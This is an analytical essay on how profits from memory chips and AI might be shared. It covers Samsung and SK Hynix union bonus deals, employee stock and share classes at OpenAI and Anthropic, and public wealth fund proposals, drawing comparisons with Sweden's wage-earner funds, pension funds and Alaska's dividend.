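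Samsung's second-largest union voted on December 3 to reject the chip bonus clause and demand new negotiations, arguing that it had authorized the main union to negotiate only the 2026 wage agreement, not a ten-year plan. Samsung refused on December 7, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 전삼노 성과급 재협상 요구 거부…"기존 합의 유효*. The company's position has some merit because the second union's negotiators signed the agreement in May. The union plans to go to court.

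Workers at suppliers and subcontractors get no share of the bonus pool. After signing the deal, Samsung announced a fund of 5 trillion won over five years for suppliers, training and disadvantaged people. According to The Online Citizen, the fund was widely seen as a response to criticism that chip profits were going mainly into employee bonuses. The fund is less than half of what the third quarter alone would add to the bonus pool, and suppliers' workers may not receive any of it directly.

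Samsung's employees outside Korea also appear to get little or nothing from the new bonus, since the chip agreement is with Korean unions. They make up about half of the company's 260,000 employees, if 78,000 people are just over 60% of the Korean workforce. In August, Samsung and the main union were still working out the rules for contract workers and people hired partway through the year (박, 2026, *삼성전자 DS 특별성과급 안내 9월로 연기…세부 지급 기준 검토*).

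### How investors reacted

Samsung's shares rose nearly 8% the morning after the deal, but so did the KOSPI, South Korea's main stock index, according to Reuters' *Samsung shares soar as strike averted* (2026). Samsung is part of that index, but for the two to rise equally, the other companies must also have risen by about 8% on average. The essay in Time presents Samsung's rise as investors rewarding a bold profit-sharing plan, but investors had also just learned that there would be no strike. One analyst told Reuters that they were relieved about this but that the deal would raise labor costs substantially.

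Later price movements don't show that investors liked the bonus either, because too much else was happening to isolate the effect of profit sharing. The shares rose more than 6% in June on a report that Samsung would buy back about 90 trillion won of its own stock, according to AsiaOne's *Samsung Electronics plans $76.5b share buyback* (2026). In October, Samsung raised its quarterly dividend more than twelvefold, to a total of 30 trillion won, because its share price was sluggish despite record profits.

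Individual investors have sued SK Hynix's chief executive, arguing that a company shouldn't pay bonuses linked to operating profit without shareholders' approval. Korean law has required this approval since March 2026 when a company pays staff with its own shares. Samsung will need it in March 2027, before it can hand over the first shares, and hasn't published an alternative in case shareholders refuse. SK Hynix's chief executive has promised to pay entirely in cash if its own shareholders vote no. Unions at other companies have made similar demands, but Nam (2026), in *Profit-linked bonuses at Samsung, SK unlikely to spread across Korean biz*, expected few companies to follow.

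### If profits or jobs disappear

These bonuses depend much more on the price of memory than on how hard anyone works. If SK Hynix's profit fell from the forecast 250 trillion won to the 2025 level of 47 trillion, the average bonus would drop by about four fifths. In a loss-making year, workers would get no bonus and the company could defer up to 3% of their wages. Weitzman argued that this kind of flexible pay would protect jobs in a recession, but neither company has gone through one under its new agreement.

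At Samsung, a small fall in profit could eliminate the new bonus. If the chip division earned just over 200 trillion won in 2027, the bonus pool would be 21 trillion won, or about 270 million won per worker, but if it earned just under 200 trillion, there would be no pool. With profit near that threshold, managers and workers would have a strong interest in which costs and sales counted toward that year.

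Automation would affect these plans differently from the French scheme, where the compulsory payment shrinks with the payroll. SK Hynix's pool depends only on profit. If the company could earn 250 trillion won with 3,500 workers instead of 35,000, those 3,500 would receive an average of about 7 billion won ($5 million) each, and the other 31,500 would get nothing.

The remaining workers might not be able to keep such a deal, though. SK Hynix's workers had to accept shares in place of some of their promised cash after only a year, even though the company still needed them. Samsung's workers won their bonus because they could stop production and a competitor wanted to hire them. If a factory could run for 18 days without its staff, a strike threat would put much less pressure on its owners to share the profit.

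## Employee stock at AI companies with small workforces

Samsung's chip workers threatened to strike for a share of the profit. AI laboratories have given their staff stock without such a threat, largely because competitors keep trying to hire the same people. The laboratories also employ far fewer people than the chip makers. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees in 2025 and Anthropic about 5,300 in September 2026, so even a modest employee stake in either company can make its whole staff rich while benefiting almost nobody else.

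### What the staff hold

OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). That is about six times what Google paid around the time it went public, after adjusting for inflation. The total was roughly $6 billion, or 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue.

The $1.5 million is one year's pay, so it doesn't measure what a typical employee has accumulated. It also leaves out later gains, because accounting rules value stock when a company grants it. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, when current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of their stock. By June 2026, when OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, its valuation was $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Stock worth $1.5 million at the first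 valuation would be worth about $2.6 million at the second, ignoring dilution from new shares.

OpenAI's employees still can't sell their shares on a public exchange. The company has delayed its IPO to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. It is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after a September plan with a minimum valuation of $1.4 trillion drew less interest from investors than the company expected.

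Anthropic's stock has traded on the Nasdaq since November 19, 2026. The initial public offering price was $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", meaning including stock the company has promised but not yet issued. Some reports put the value at only $1.27 trillion after the first day, even though the price had risen, because they counted only issued shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported a price of $87.64 on November 23.

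*Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's employees held an estimated $232 billion at the IPO price, or about $44 million each. Readers can check this estimate against the company's amended filing, which lists 1.77 billion options and 1.07 billion restricted stock units, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the options let employees buy stock at an average of $2.91 per share.

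- Options: 1.77 billion × ($83 − $2.91) = $142 billion
- Stock units: 1.07 billion × $83 = $89 billion

The sum is $231 billion, so the published figure appears to cover only these two kinds of award. If so, it excludes shares employees already own, and it may include options held by people who have left. The average of $44 million is therefore rough, but the awards alone come to about 15% of the company.

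By standard measures, employee ownership at Anthropic is unusually broad. Cameron cites an estimate that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper. Employees also own a share of the company many times larger than an ESOP typically owns in a listed company.

### Early and late arrivals

The same estimate puts up to 2,800 employees above $10 million and 600 above $100 million (CNBC's count, cited by Fore, is at least 400). If 2,800 of 5,300 people have more than $10 million, the median is probably not far above $10 million, or about a quarter of the average. The top 600 would together have at least $60 billion, more than a quarter of the total.

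Most of this gap seems to come from when people joined. Employees hired in 2023 have stakes of at least $100 million, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO*. Suppose two engineers do identical work and each received $300,000 of stock on joining. The first joined when a share was worth $3 and received 100,000 shares, which were worth $8.3 million at the IPO. The second joined when a share was worth $83 and received about 3,600 shares, which were still worth $300,000 at the IPO.

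Ordinary savers are in the second engineer's position. They can now buy Anthropic stock, and index funds may soon hold it in their retirement accounts (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*), but the price they pay already includes the company's first five years of growth.

Very little of the employees' wealth comes from profit the company has already made. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of about 11%, which implies a profit of just under $1.9 billion. If Anthropic paid its staff a tenth of operating profit, as SK Hynix does, each employee would have received about $35,000 for the quarter. The $44 million is far larger because investors valued the company at roughly 200 times its annualized profit. They expect profits to grow enormously, and employees who own stock already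 have a claim on that growth.

Those expectations can change quickly. Anthropic's stock reached $114.99 on its first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. At that price, the average employee's awards were worth about $61 million, but two trading days later they were worth $46 million. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026, so they had to keep at least 90% of it while the price fell. Still, concentration risk is a smaller problem for them than for a typical ESOP member, because the average employee would have about $3.5 million left even if the price fell 90% from the IPO level.

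### Dividing the same stake among more people

In May 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. A hypothetical 10% employee stake would have been worth $19.3 million per person if divided equally among 5,000 employees, or $284 per person if divided among 340 million US residents. The table updates these figures to the time of the IPO and adds estimates of the actual awards.

| | Hypothetical 10%, May 2026 | Hypothetical 10%, IPO price | Estimated actual awards, IPO price |
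|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $965 billion | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Value of the stake | $96.5 billion | $150 billion | $232 billion |
| Employees | 5,000 | 5,300 | 5,300 |
| Per employee | $19.3 million | $28.3 million | $43.8 million |
| Per US resident | $284 | $441 | $682 |

The last row shows a one-time payment, not an annual one. For a 10% stake to be worth even $10,000 per resident, Anthropic would have to be worth $34 trillion, about 23 times its IPO valuation. If residents owned the entire company at its current valuation, each would have about $4,400, earning $220 a year at a 5% return.

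The calculation also shows that, at today's prices, the stock of a single AI company could not replace anyone's wages if it were spread over the whole country. Wider distribution would answer the objection that employee stock at Anthropic concentrates the money, but replacing wages would take a share of many companies, or much larger AI profits than investors now expect.

Employee ownership looks very different at a company with many employees. The next table uses the same value, $1.5 trillion, for each company to isolate the effect of headcount. Samsung represents a large manufacturer, and Walmart, with roughly 2.1 million employees, represents a large retailer.

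| Who shares a 10% stake in a $1.5 trillion company | People | Stock per person |
|---|---|---|
| A workforce the size of Anthropic's | 5,300 | $28.3 million |
| A workforce the size of Samsung's worldwide | 260,000 | $577,000 |
| A workforce the size of Walmart's | 2.1 million | $71,000 |
| All US residents | 340 million | $441 |

A 10% stake in the retailer would give each worker about as much employer stock as the average private-company ESOP account holds. It would add usefully to the savings of people who mostly have little, and it would reach about 400 times as many families as the same stake in Anthropic. But if the retailer reached $1.5 trillion by replacing cashiers and warehouse workers with machines, it would have fewer than 2.1 million employees to share the stock with.

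### Money without votes, votes without money

Owning stock usually means having both a claim on profit and a vote. Anthropic has separated the two almost completely, with five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profit | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires it |
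| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its Class E employee stock as having limited voting rights and no economic rights. Employees' financial gains come from their options and stock units instead. By contrast, workers in a private-company ESOP usually have a financial stake but no vote in board elections.

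According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the Class F share held by Anthropic's founders decides general votes, which elect three of the seven directors. A trust elects the other four. The founders own about 240 million ordinary shares each, and together they own roughly 9% of the fully diluted company. If they gave away 80% of that, as they have pledged, they would own less than 2% and still have 50.1% of the general vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that new stock can't dilute the Class F share and that the share disappears only after the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the issued stock but have no general vote.

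Employees do have some influence. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. That could matter a great deal in a dispute over how to run the company, for example over safety, but employees can't act alone. OpenAI has also separated money from control, but more simply, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, owns no stock in the company.

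Stock spreads income through its claim on profit, so Class N stock would work as well as Class A for that purpose. Votes matter to workers who want a say in what the company automates or in how much stock future employees receive. A law requiring AI companies to be "10% employee-owned" would need to specify whether it meant claims on profit or votes. Otherwise, a company could comply by issuing something like Class E stock, which pays nothing.

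### Would the money spread anyway?

#### Taxes

Employees owe tax on stock pay, and governments can spend that revenue on everyone. If federal and state governments together took 40% of the $232 billion, they would collect about $93 billion, a one-time sum equal to $273 per US resident. The net gain would be smaller because a company can generally deduct stock pay from its taxable profit when the employee is taxed on it. At the 21% corporate rate, the deduction could eventually save Anthropic up to $49 billion, reducing the net gain to as little as about $130 per resident.

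The federal government may collect more tax when employees receive stock than if outside investors had kept it. It usually taxes stock units as wages, at rates of up to 37%, while investors pay lower rates on long-term gains and can defer the tax by not selling. A higher tax on large gains would raise more, but it would work about as well if the gains had gone to investors, so employee ownership would add little to the redistribution.

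#### Giving

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a program for donating stock. The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge and one for each share from newer employees. According to Canelakes, TechCrunch estimated that, at a share price of $95, employees had pledged about $23 billion and the match would add $53 billion.

By the same method as above, the employees' awards were worth about $265 billion at that price, so employees had pledged around 9% of their awards. That is generous by ordinary standards, but most of the $76 billion would come from the match. Anthropic pays the match in stock, so every shareholder bears the cost through dilution, as the title of Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* suggests.

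The $76 billion would come to about $224 per US resident if charities divided it equally. They won't, and there is a good argument that they shouldn't, because the same money could do far more for people in extreme poverty abroad. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the philosopher Peter Singer hopes it will be used for that purpose. Other donors are interested in animal welfare. Americans who lose their jobs to AI have no right to any of the money, and donors may not prioritize them.

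The timing of payments to charities is also uncertain. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. They can then put stock in a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them an immediate tax deduction but doesn't have to pay out a minimum to charities each year.

The 80% of their stock that the seven founders promised to give away was worth $112 billion at the IPO price, more than the employees' pledges and the match combined. Canelakes reports that Anthropic's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Public policy can't depend on them, though the founders may well keep their word. The company's separate Public Benefit Fund is closer to a permanent stake for outsiders, though Anthropic controls it.

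In a widely shared analysis, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the valuations of leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended charitable giving. That would be an increase of about 6% over the $617 billion Americans gave in 2025. This would be good news for nonprofits, but the amount is small compared with a large shift of national income from wages to profits.

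#### Hiring

AI laboratories may hire many more people. OpenAI listed over 450 open positions in the United States in February 2026. Managers decide on hiring, so employees can't protect their own shares by keeping newcomers out, as members of a cooperative might.

Even very fast growth wouldn't make this ownership broad. If Anthropic had ten times as many employees, they would still be about 0.04% of the US private-sector workforce. The stock would also be divided much less equally among them than the averages imply, because new hires receive stock at the current price.

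Anthropic may not keep hiring rapidly. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI. If that succeeds, the company could keep growing with few additional researchers. Rivals might also compete less to hire those researchers, which would weaken the reason they get so much stock.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2026 letter, which Fore quotes, that if AI made companies valuable enough, they might be able to keep paying employees whose work no longer added economic value. Anthropic could easily afford this. Paying 5,300 people $300,000 a year would cost $1.6 billion, or about 2% of annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

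A retailer with 2.1 million employees would need $63 billion a year to pay each of them $30,000. If a competitor automated the same jobs and didn't pay its former staff, it could charge less and take the retailer's customers. Amodei's idea therefore suits companies with few employees and few competitors, so it would help relatively few people.

### Companies that use AI

The profits from AI may not stay with the companies that develop it. Suppose an insurer with 10,000 employees can save $100 million a year by using an AI system that costs its developer $20 million to provide. If only one developer has a good enough system, that developer can charge nearly $100 million and keep most of the gain. If three developers have equally good systems, competition pushes the price toward $20 million, and the insurer keeps about $80 million. If all the other insurers buy the same system, they will probably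 compete by cutting premiums until their customers have most of the $80 million.

Employee ownership of the insurer matters most in the second case. If its workers own 30% of the company, their share of the $80 million is $24 million, or $2,400 each. In the first case they get almost nothing, and in the third they benefit mainly as insurance customers.

The same comparison can be made for the whole economy. Suppose AI saves $140 billion a year, or $1,000 for each of the roughly 140 million private-sector workers in the United States. Suppose also that employees own 30% of every company, as in Dudley and Rouen's simulation, and that AI developers have 10,000 employees in total.

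| Who keeps the $140 billion | Part that goes to employee-owners | Number of people who share it | Average per person, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | $42 billion | 10,000 employees | $4.2 million |
| Companies that use AI | $42 billion | 140 million employees | $300 |
| Consumers, through lower prices | None | 340 million residents | $412, from the full $140 billion |

In the first two rows, the other $98 billion goes to the companies' outside owners. Consumers in the third row gain more on average than employees in the second, without needing to own anything. An ownership policy would therefore be most useful where companies that use AI can keep their savings for years, for instance because they have patents, strong brands or licenses that competitors can't easily get. Many of the small businesses that advocates hope to convert to ESOPs have a similar advantage, such as a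 specialized product, but many others compete mainly on price.

The $300 is also only an average. The savings would be largest at companies that replaced the most people, so the biggest payments would go to the workers who kept their jobs there. Public employees would still get nothing, and laid-off workers could get nothing too.

Suppliers are a fourth group that could keep the money. Anthropic's contracts, almost all for computing power and infrastructure, require it to pay about $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, according to Zinner. That is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A large part of what customers pay Anthropic therefore goes to cloud providers and chip makers, some of which, like SK Hynix, share their profit with a much larger workforce.

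Anthropic's valuation suggests that investors expect AI developers to keep much of the gains from AI, but the investors could be wrong. Gerry Tsoukalas, an Oxford professor who cowrote *The AI Layoff Trap*, told Newsweek that the valuation "assumes it wins at absolutely everything" and that Chinese rivals could threaten it. If such competition forced down the price of AI, Anthropic's employees would lose much of their paper wealth, while companies that buy AI could share more profit or lower their prices.

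## Funds that give people outside the company a share

A clerk who loses a job to Anthropic's software has no claim on the stock that Anthropic's employees own. A citizens' fund could give the clerk a share of the company's gains. Such a fund is publicly held and pays its investment returns to residents, whether or not they work for the companies it owns.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks ways of sharing AI wealth by how much control people get over the capital. A basic income gives people money, but they can influence companies only by voting in elections. A public fund makes the state a shareholder on their behalf. Under "universal basic capital", each person owns stock directly. None of these requires a job at a profitable company. Sweden, American pension funds and Alaska each found a different way to make people's share less dependent on having such a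 job.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

In 1975 Rudolf Meidner, an economist at LO, Sweden's confederation of blue-collar unions, proposed that larger companies issue new shares worth 20% of their profit every year to union-run funds. He mainly wanted to correct a side effect of LO's wage policy. LO bargained for equal pay for equal work, so a forklift driver earned about as much at a thriving exporter as at a struggling sawmill. This helped low-paid workers, but it left the exporter's owners with money they would otherwise have paid in wages.

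Giving the exporter's workers stock in the exporter would have brought back the inequality that LO was trying to remove, so Meidner wanted no individual accounts. The funds would vote the shares and spend the dividends on purposes such as training rather than pay them to individual workers.

The transfer would have been slow. If a company's yearly profit is 10% of the value of its stock, 20% of that profit pays for 2% more shares each year. The original owners' share after t years is 1/1.02ᵗ, which falls to one half after 35 years. Sweden held elections every three years, so the plan would have had to survive about twelve elections in that time. LO's allies, the Social Democrats, lost the first one in 1976, though nuclear power was also a major issue.

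The law that the Social Democrats passed in December 1983, after returning to power, kept little of the plan. Five regional funds received money from a tax on high profits and a small payroll charge, and they had to buy their shares on the stock market. The government appointed their boards, with a majority of employee representatives. No fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company, and payments into the funds would stop after 1990. About 75,000 people had marched in Stockholm that October to oppose even this reduced version.

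The center-right government that took office in 1991 abolished the funds, which owned only a few percent of the stock market, and put much of the money into research foundations. The funds were too small and short-lived to show how collective ownership affects investment. Their politics are more informative, because business owners had a definite loss to fight against, while a typical worker received nothing they would miss.

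### Pension funds

American workers acquired a large part of the stock market with much less argument. In *The Unseen Revolution* (1976), the management writer Peter Drucker pointed out that employees' pension funds already owned at least a quarter of US companies' stock, which he considered more than enough for control. He expected them to own at least half by 1985 and called the result "pension fund socialism".

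Pension funds never came to own a majority of stock, and workers didn't gain control through the shares the funds did own, because trustees and investment firms vote them. The 1974 law that established ESOPs also requires trustees of private plans to serve only members' interest in their benefits. A trustee who reduced the fund's returns by voting against automation to save members' jobs would probably be breaking the law.

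Pension plan members don't always get the profits from the plan's investments. A traditional pension promises a fixed amount, often based on salary. If AI doubles the value of the fund's stock, the retiree's check stays the same and the employer can contribute less. A 401(k) passes both gains and losses on to the worker. Both kinds of plan can spread money over hundreds of companies, so they have much less concentration risk than an ESOP. They do less for people who earn little or are often out of work, because those people build up little in either.

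### Alaska's dividend

The Alaska Permanent Fund started in 1977 with $734,000 of oil money, according to ImpactAlpha's *Joseph Blasi*. By 2026 it had more than $89 billion. A state corporation invests it in stocks, bonds and property around the world and votes the shares. Nearly everyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year, including children, receives the same yearly dividend.

People might work less if they get money without working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested this in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose labor markets had resembled Alaska's before the first dividend in 1982. The dividend had no measurable effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. They suggest that some people worked fewer hours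 while dividend spending created jobs in local businesses. Consistent with this explanation, employment did better in industries that sell to Alaskans than in those that sell elsewhere.

The result is evidence against the fear that a modest dividend would lead large numbers of people to stop working, but it is much weaker evidence about a payment large enough to live on. The state was also distributing income from oil it sold to outsiders. A national fund that paid people with money taken from other residents might not create the same extra demand.

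Alaskans' experience since 2016 has been less encouraging. That year, facing a budget deficit after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. A 2018 law let the legislature use part of the fund's returns for the ordinary budget, so each year it now weighs the dividend against spending on schools and roads. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025, about the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation. The older formula, which is still law, would have paid more than $3,000.

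The fund has grown to roughly $120,000 per resident. Five percent of that would be about $6,000 a year, so residents receive only around a sixth of it directly. They get much of the rest as public services, and they pay no state income tax. But a $1,000 cut in the dividend costs a poor family of five $5,000 and a rich person living alone $1,000. Blasi told ImpactAlpha that politicians had decided to "raid" the dividends. Public ownership of the fund and a check for almost every voter didn't protect the payments.

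Other governments use their funds for public spending and never promised residents checks. Norway's $2.1 trillion oil fund covers about a fifth of the national budget, and New Mexico's $67 billion fund pays for more than a quarter of the state's school costs.

### How a public fund could get AI stock

The 2026 proposals differ most in whether the public would buy its shares, receive them as a gift or collect them as a tax.

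#### Buying

Joseph Blasi, who has studied employee ownership for more than half a century, wants a national "AI permanent fund" and separate state funds. He would raise money from state budgets, tax-free bonds, donations, and taxes on the AI industry's use of electricity, land and the internet. The funds could also apply Kelso's method to citizens by borrowing from the Treasury or the Federal Reserve at no interest, buying stock, and repaying the loans out of the stock's returns.

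The public would gain only what the stock earned above the cost of the loan. If a state borrows $10 billion at 4% and buys AI stock that returns 7%, it makes $300 million a year. If the stock falls by half, the state still owes $10 billion but has only $5 billion of stock. Taxpayers, including the clerk the fund was supposed to help, would have to make up the difference. A zero-interest loan would make a gain more likely, but it would also be a subsidy.

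Blasi also suggests that AI companies give each state fund options on 1% of their stock every year. The options would pay off only if the stock price later rose. A fund with options on $10 billion of stock would gain $10 billion if the price doubled and lose nothing if it fell. This would give the public part of the growth without taking much of what existing shareholders already have. With 50 state funds, however, the options would cover up to half of a company's current stock every year, so states would need to share one allotment.

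The first payments would go to retirees whose jobs AI had affected, then to affected workers near retirement, and then to young children as "baby bonds". A bookkeeper laid off at 35 might therefore wait years for a payment. At the start, Blasi would also exclude the top tenth of earners and require recipients to do weekly service for nonprofits.

Blasi, a leading advocate of employee ownership, also wants public funds for people whom no employee stock plan reaches. He would still require the dominant AI companies to offer stock to all their workers as a condition of using shared infrastructure, and thinks they could easily include contractors. His favorite example shows why both stock plans and public funds are necessary. A 3% ESOP at ExxonMobil, he says, can give the average employee several hundred thousand dollars. With a company value of $500 billion and 60,000 employees, it comes to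 $250,000 each. The amount is so large because the company has few workers for its value, which also means that the plan reaches few people.

#### Accepting a gift

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" for every citizen. According to the proposal, as quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the fund could own both AI companies and companies that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. Owning both is sensible because nobody knows which group will keep the profits. The proposal does not specify where the fund's initial money would come from, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

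The companies could donate stock. *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026) describes very preliminary talks about OpenAI giving the government 5% of the company, with other laboratories doing the same. At OpenAI's June valuation, 5% was worth about $125 per US resident. *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was not discussing such a gift, and that the government would probably need Congress's permission to hold the stock.

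The federal government already owns 10% of the chip maker Intel, one of about 30 such deals, according to CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. It bought the stake with money left over from a grant program. Asking for stock in return for subsidies is easier to defend than taking it, but residents receive no dividend from the Intel stake because no federal fund exists to distribute one.

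#### Taking stock as a tax

In 2021 Sam Altman proposed that companies above a certain size give a fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. Every adult American would receive cash and stock from the fund, according to *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026). If nobody sold the shares, the public would own half of each company after 28 years. Meidner's plan would take longer to reach half at a company whose annual profit is 10% of its value.

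At today's AI laboratories, a levy based on profit would transfer ownership far more slowly than one based on market value, because market value already includes the growth that investors expect. Anthropic's annualized profit is only about 0.5% of its IPO valuation. A fifth of that profit would pay for 0.1% more shares a year, so the fund would need about 700 years to own half the company.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would put half of each covered company's shares into a public fund at once. It would cover companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026), from the senator's office, estimates the fund's initial value at $7 trillion. A yearly payout of 5% would come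 to just over $1,000 per resident, though the bill would also allow spending on health care, education and housing. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares.

The payout would be hard to fund, because AI laboratories earn far less than 5% of their market value and companies that are still expanding may pay no dividends at all. The fund would then have to sell stock. If it sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake in each company would shrink from 50% to 30% in ten years. The payout would also halve if stock prices halved. The senator's office says that if AI stocks fell, the companies would bear the losses and not the government. This is right in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the stock.

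Employees would lose as well. To give the fund half, a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones, which would roughly halve the value of its workers' stock. Giving the fund half of the votes could also be difficult. The summary *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* says companies would hand over stock in exact proportion to what is outstanding. At Anthropic, a single founders' share carries 50.1% of the general vote, and it isn't obvious how a company would hand over half of one share. Half of the ordinary shares alone would bring only about a quarter of the vote.

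Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) noted that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but President Trump, who prefers voluntary stakes, could veto the bill.

Here is how these arrangements compare with an ESOP:

| Arrangement | Who benefits | How it gets stock | Who votes it | What it owns |
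|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private-company ESOP | The company's workers | Usually a loan repaid from company earnings | A trustee, on most matters | Mostly one company |
| Meidner's plan | Wage earners as a group | New shares worth 20% of profit | Union-run funds | Larger Swedish companies |
| Swedish funds as enacted | Wage earners as a group | Purchases from taxes on profits and payroll | Boards with an employee majority | Mostly listed Swedish companies |
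| Pension funds | Plan members | Contributions from employers and workers | Trustees and investment firms | Usually hundreds of companies |
| Alaska Permanent Fund | Nearly all residents | Purchases with oil revenue | A state corporation | Assets worldwide |
| Blasi's funds | Older displaced workers and children first | Loans, taxes, gifts and options | Not settled | A range of AI companies |
| OpenAI's fund | Every citizen | Not settled | Not settled | AI companies and companies that use AI |
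| Sanders's fund | All US residents | A one-time tax of half the stock | A public commission | Large AI companies |

### What the 69% supported

Many news reports in July 2026 said that 69% of Americans supported making AI companies hand over half of their stock. The figure comes from a survey of 849 adults that the polling company Verasight conducted and sponsored on June 18 and 19. Verasight told respondents that a senator had proposed a law requiring AI companies to transfer the stock to "a fund owned by the American public". According to Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 21% strongly supported the proposal and 48% somewhat supported it.

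Another 841 people, chosen at random, read that the senator was Bernie Sanders, and 64% of them supported the proposal. With groups of this size, the five-point difference could be due to chance. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 59% of Republicans who read about an unnamed senator supported the proposal, as did 48% of those who read that he was Sanders.

The question didn't mention who would lose the stock, whether anyone would pay for it or who would control the fund, and it had no "don't know" option. Most supporters chose "somewhat", so some might change their minds after hearing the case against it. *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports another Verasight survey from that month, which let people tick any AI policies they wanted from a list. The most popular, a tax that would pay for a dividend, got 39.9%. That was a different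 policy, but the contrast suggests that many people approve of sharing AI wealth when asked about it but wouldn't think to demand it.

### Property and investment

Shareholders would call the Sanders bill expropriation. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the two law professors whose article was the model for the bill, reply in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that it is a tax paid in stock. They cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The decision shows that a tax need not be paid in cash, but Maryland took only a tenth of the empty shells, and a court might treat taking half of a company differently.

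They also argue that the public is owed something because companies trained their models on its writing and data. This is a reasonable moral claim, but it doesn't show that the public's share should be half, and many of the people who wrote the training data aren't American.

In *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Leddy reports an objection from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. That is true of the oil in the ground, but much of Norway's money came from taxing oil companies' profits at 78%. The companies kept investing because they could deduct their costs, whereas taking half of a company's stock allows for no such deduction.

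The effect on investment depends mostly on what founders expect. A one-time tax on existing companies can't undo what they have built, but the bill would also apply to every new company that reached $200 million in AI sales. Suppose an investor can put $100 million into a startup that has an even chance of making the stake worth $300 million and otherwise fails. The expected value is $150 million, so the investment is worth making. If the government takes half of the stock on success, the expected value falls to $75 million and the investor declines. If it takes 5%, the expected value is $142.5 million and the investment still makes sense.

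Companies might also stay just under $200 million, as French companies stayed just under 100 employees, or move abroad. The bill has rules against moving headquarters to avoid the tax. Relocation matters less once the public owns stock because, as Trammell and Ho point out, shareholders keep their claim on a company wherever it goes, while a tax authority often loses its claim.

A fund that buys stock at the market price avoids this objection, but it redistributes much less because it pays for its shares. Taking more stock without paying lets a fund give more to residents and also makes the objection stronger.

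### Political control

The federal government would own companies that it also regulates. "It buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them," DeHaven writes. If the government held OpenAI stock, officials who blocked a new OpenAI model could reduce the value of the public's stake.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz think this danger is worst in the voluntary version, which they describe as companies bribing the president to delay regulation. A later administration could cancel a private agreement without a public decision. The Sanders bill would instead give the shares to seven Senate-confirmed commissioners, no more than four of them from one party, a structure Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare to the Federal Reserve.

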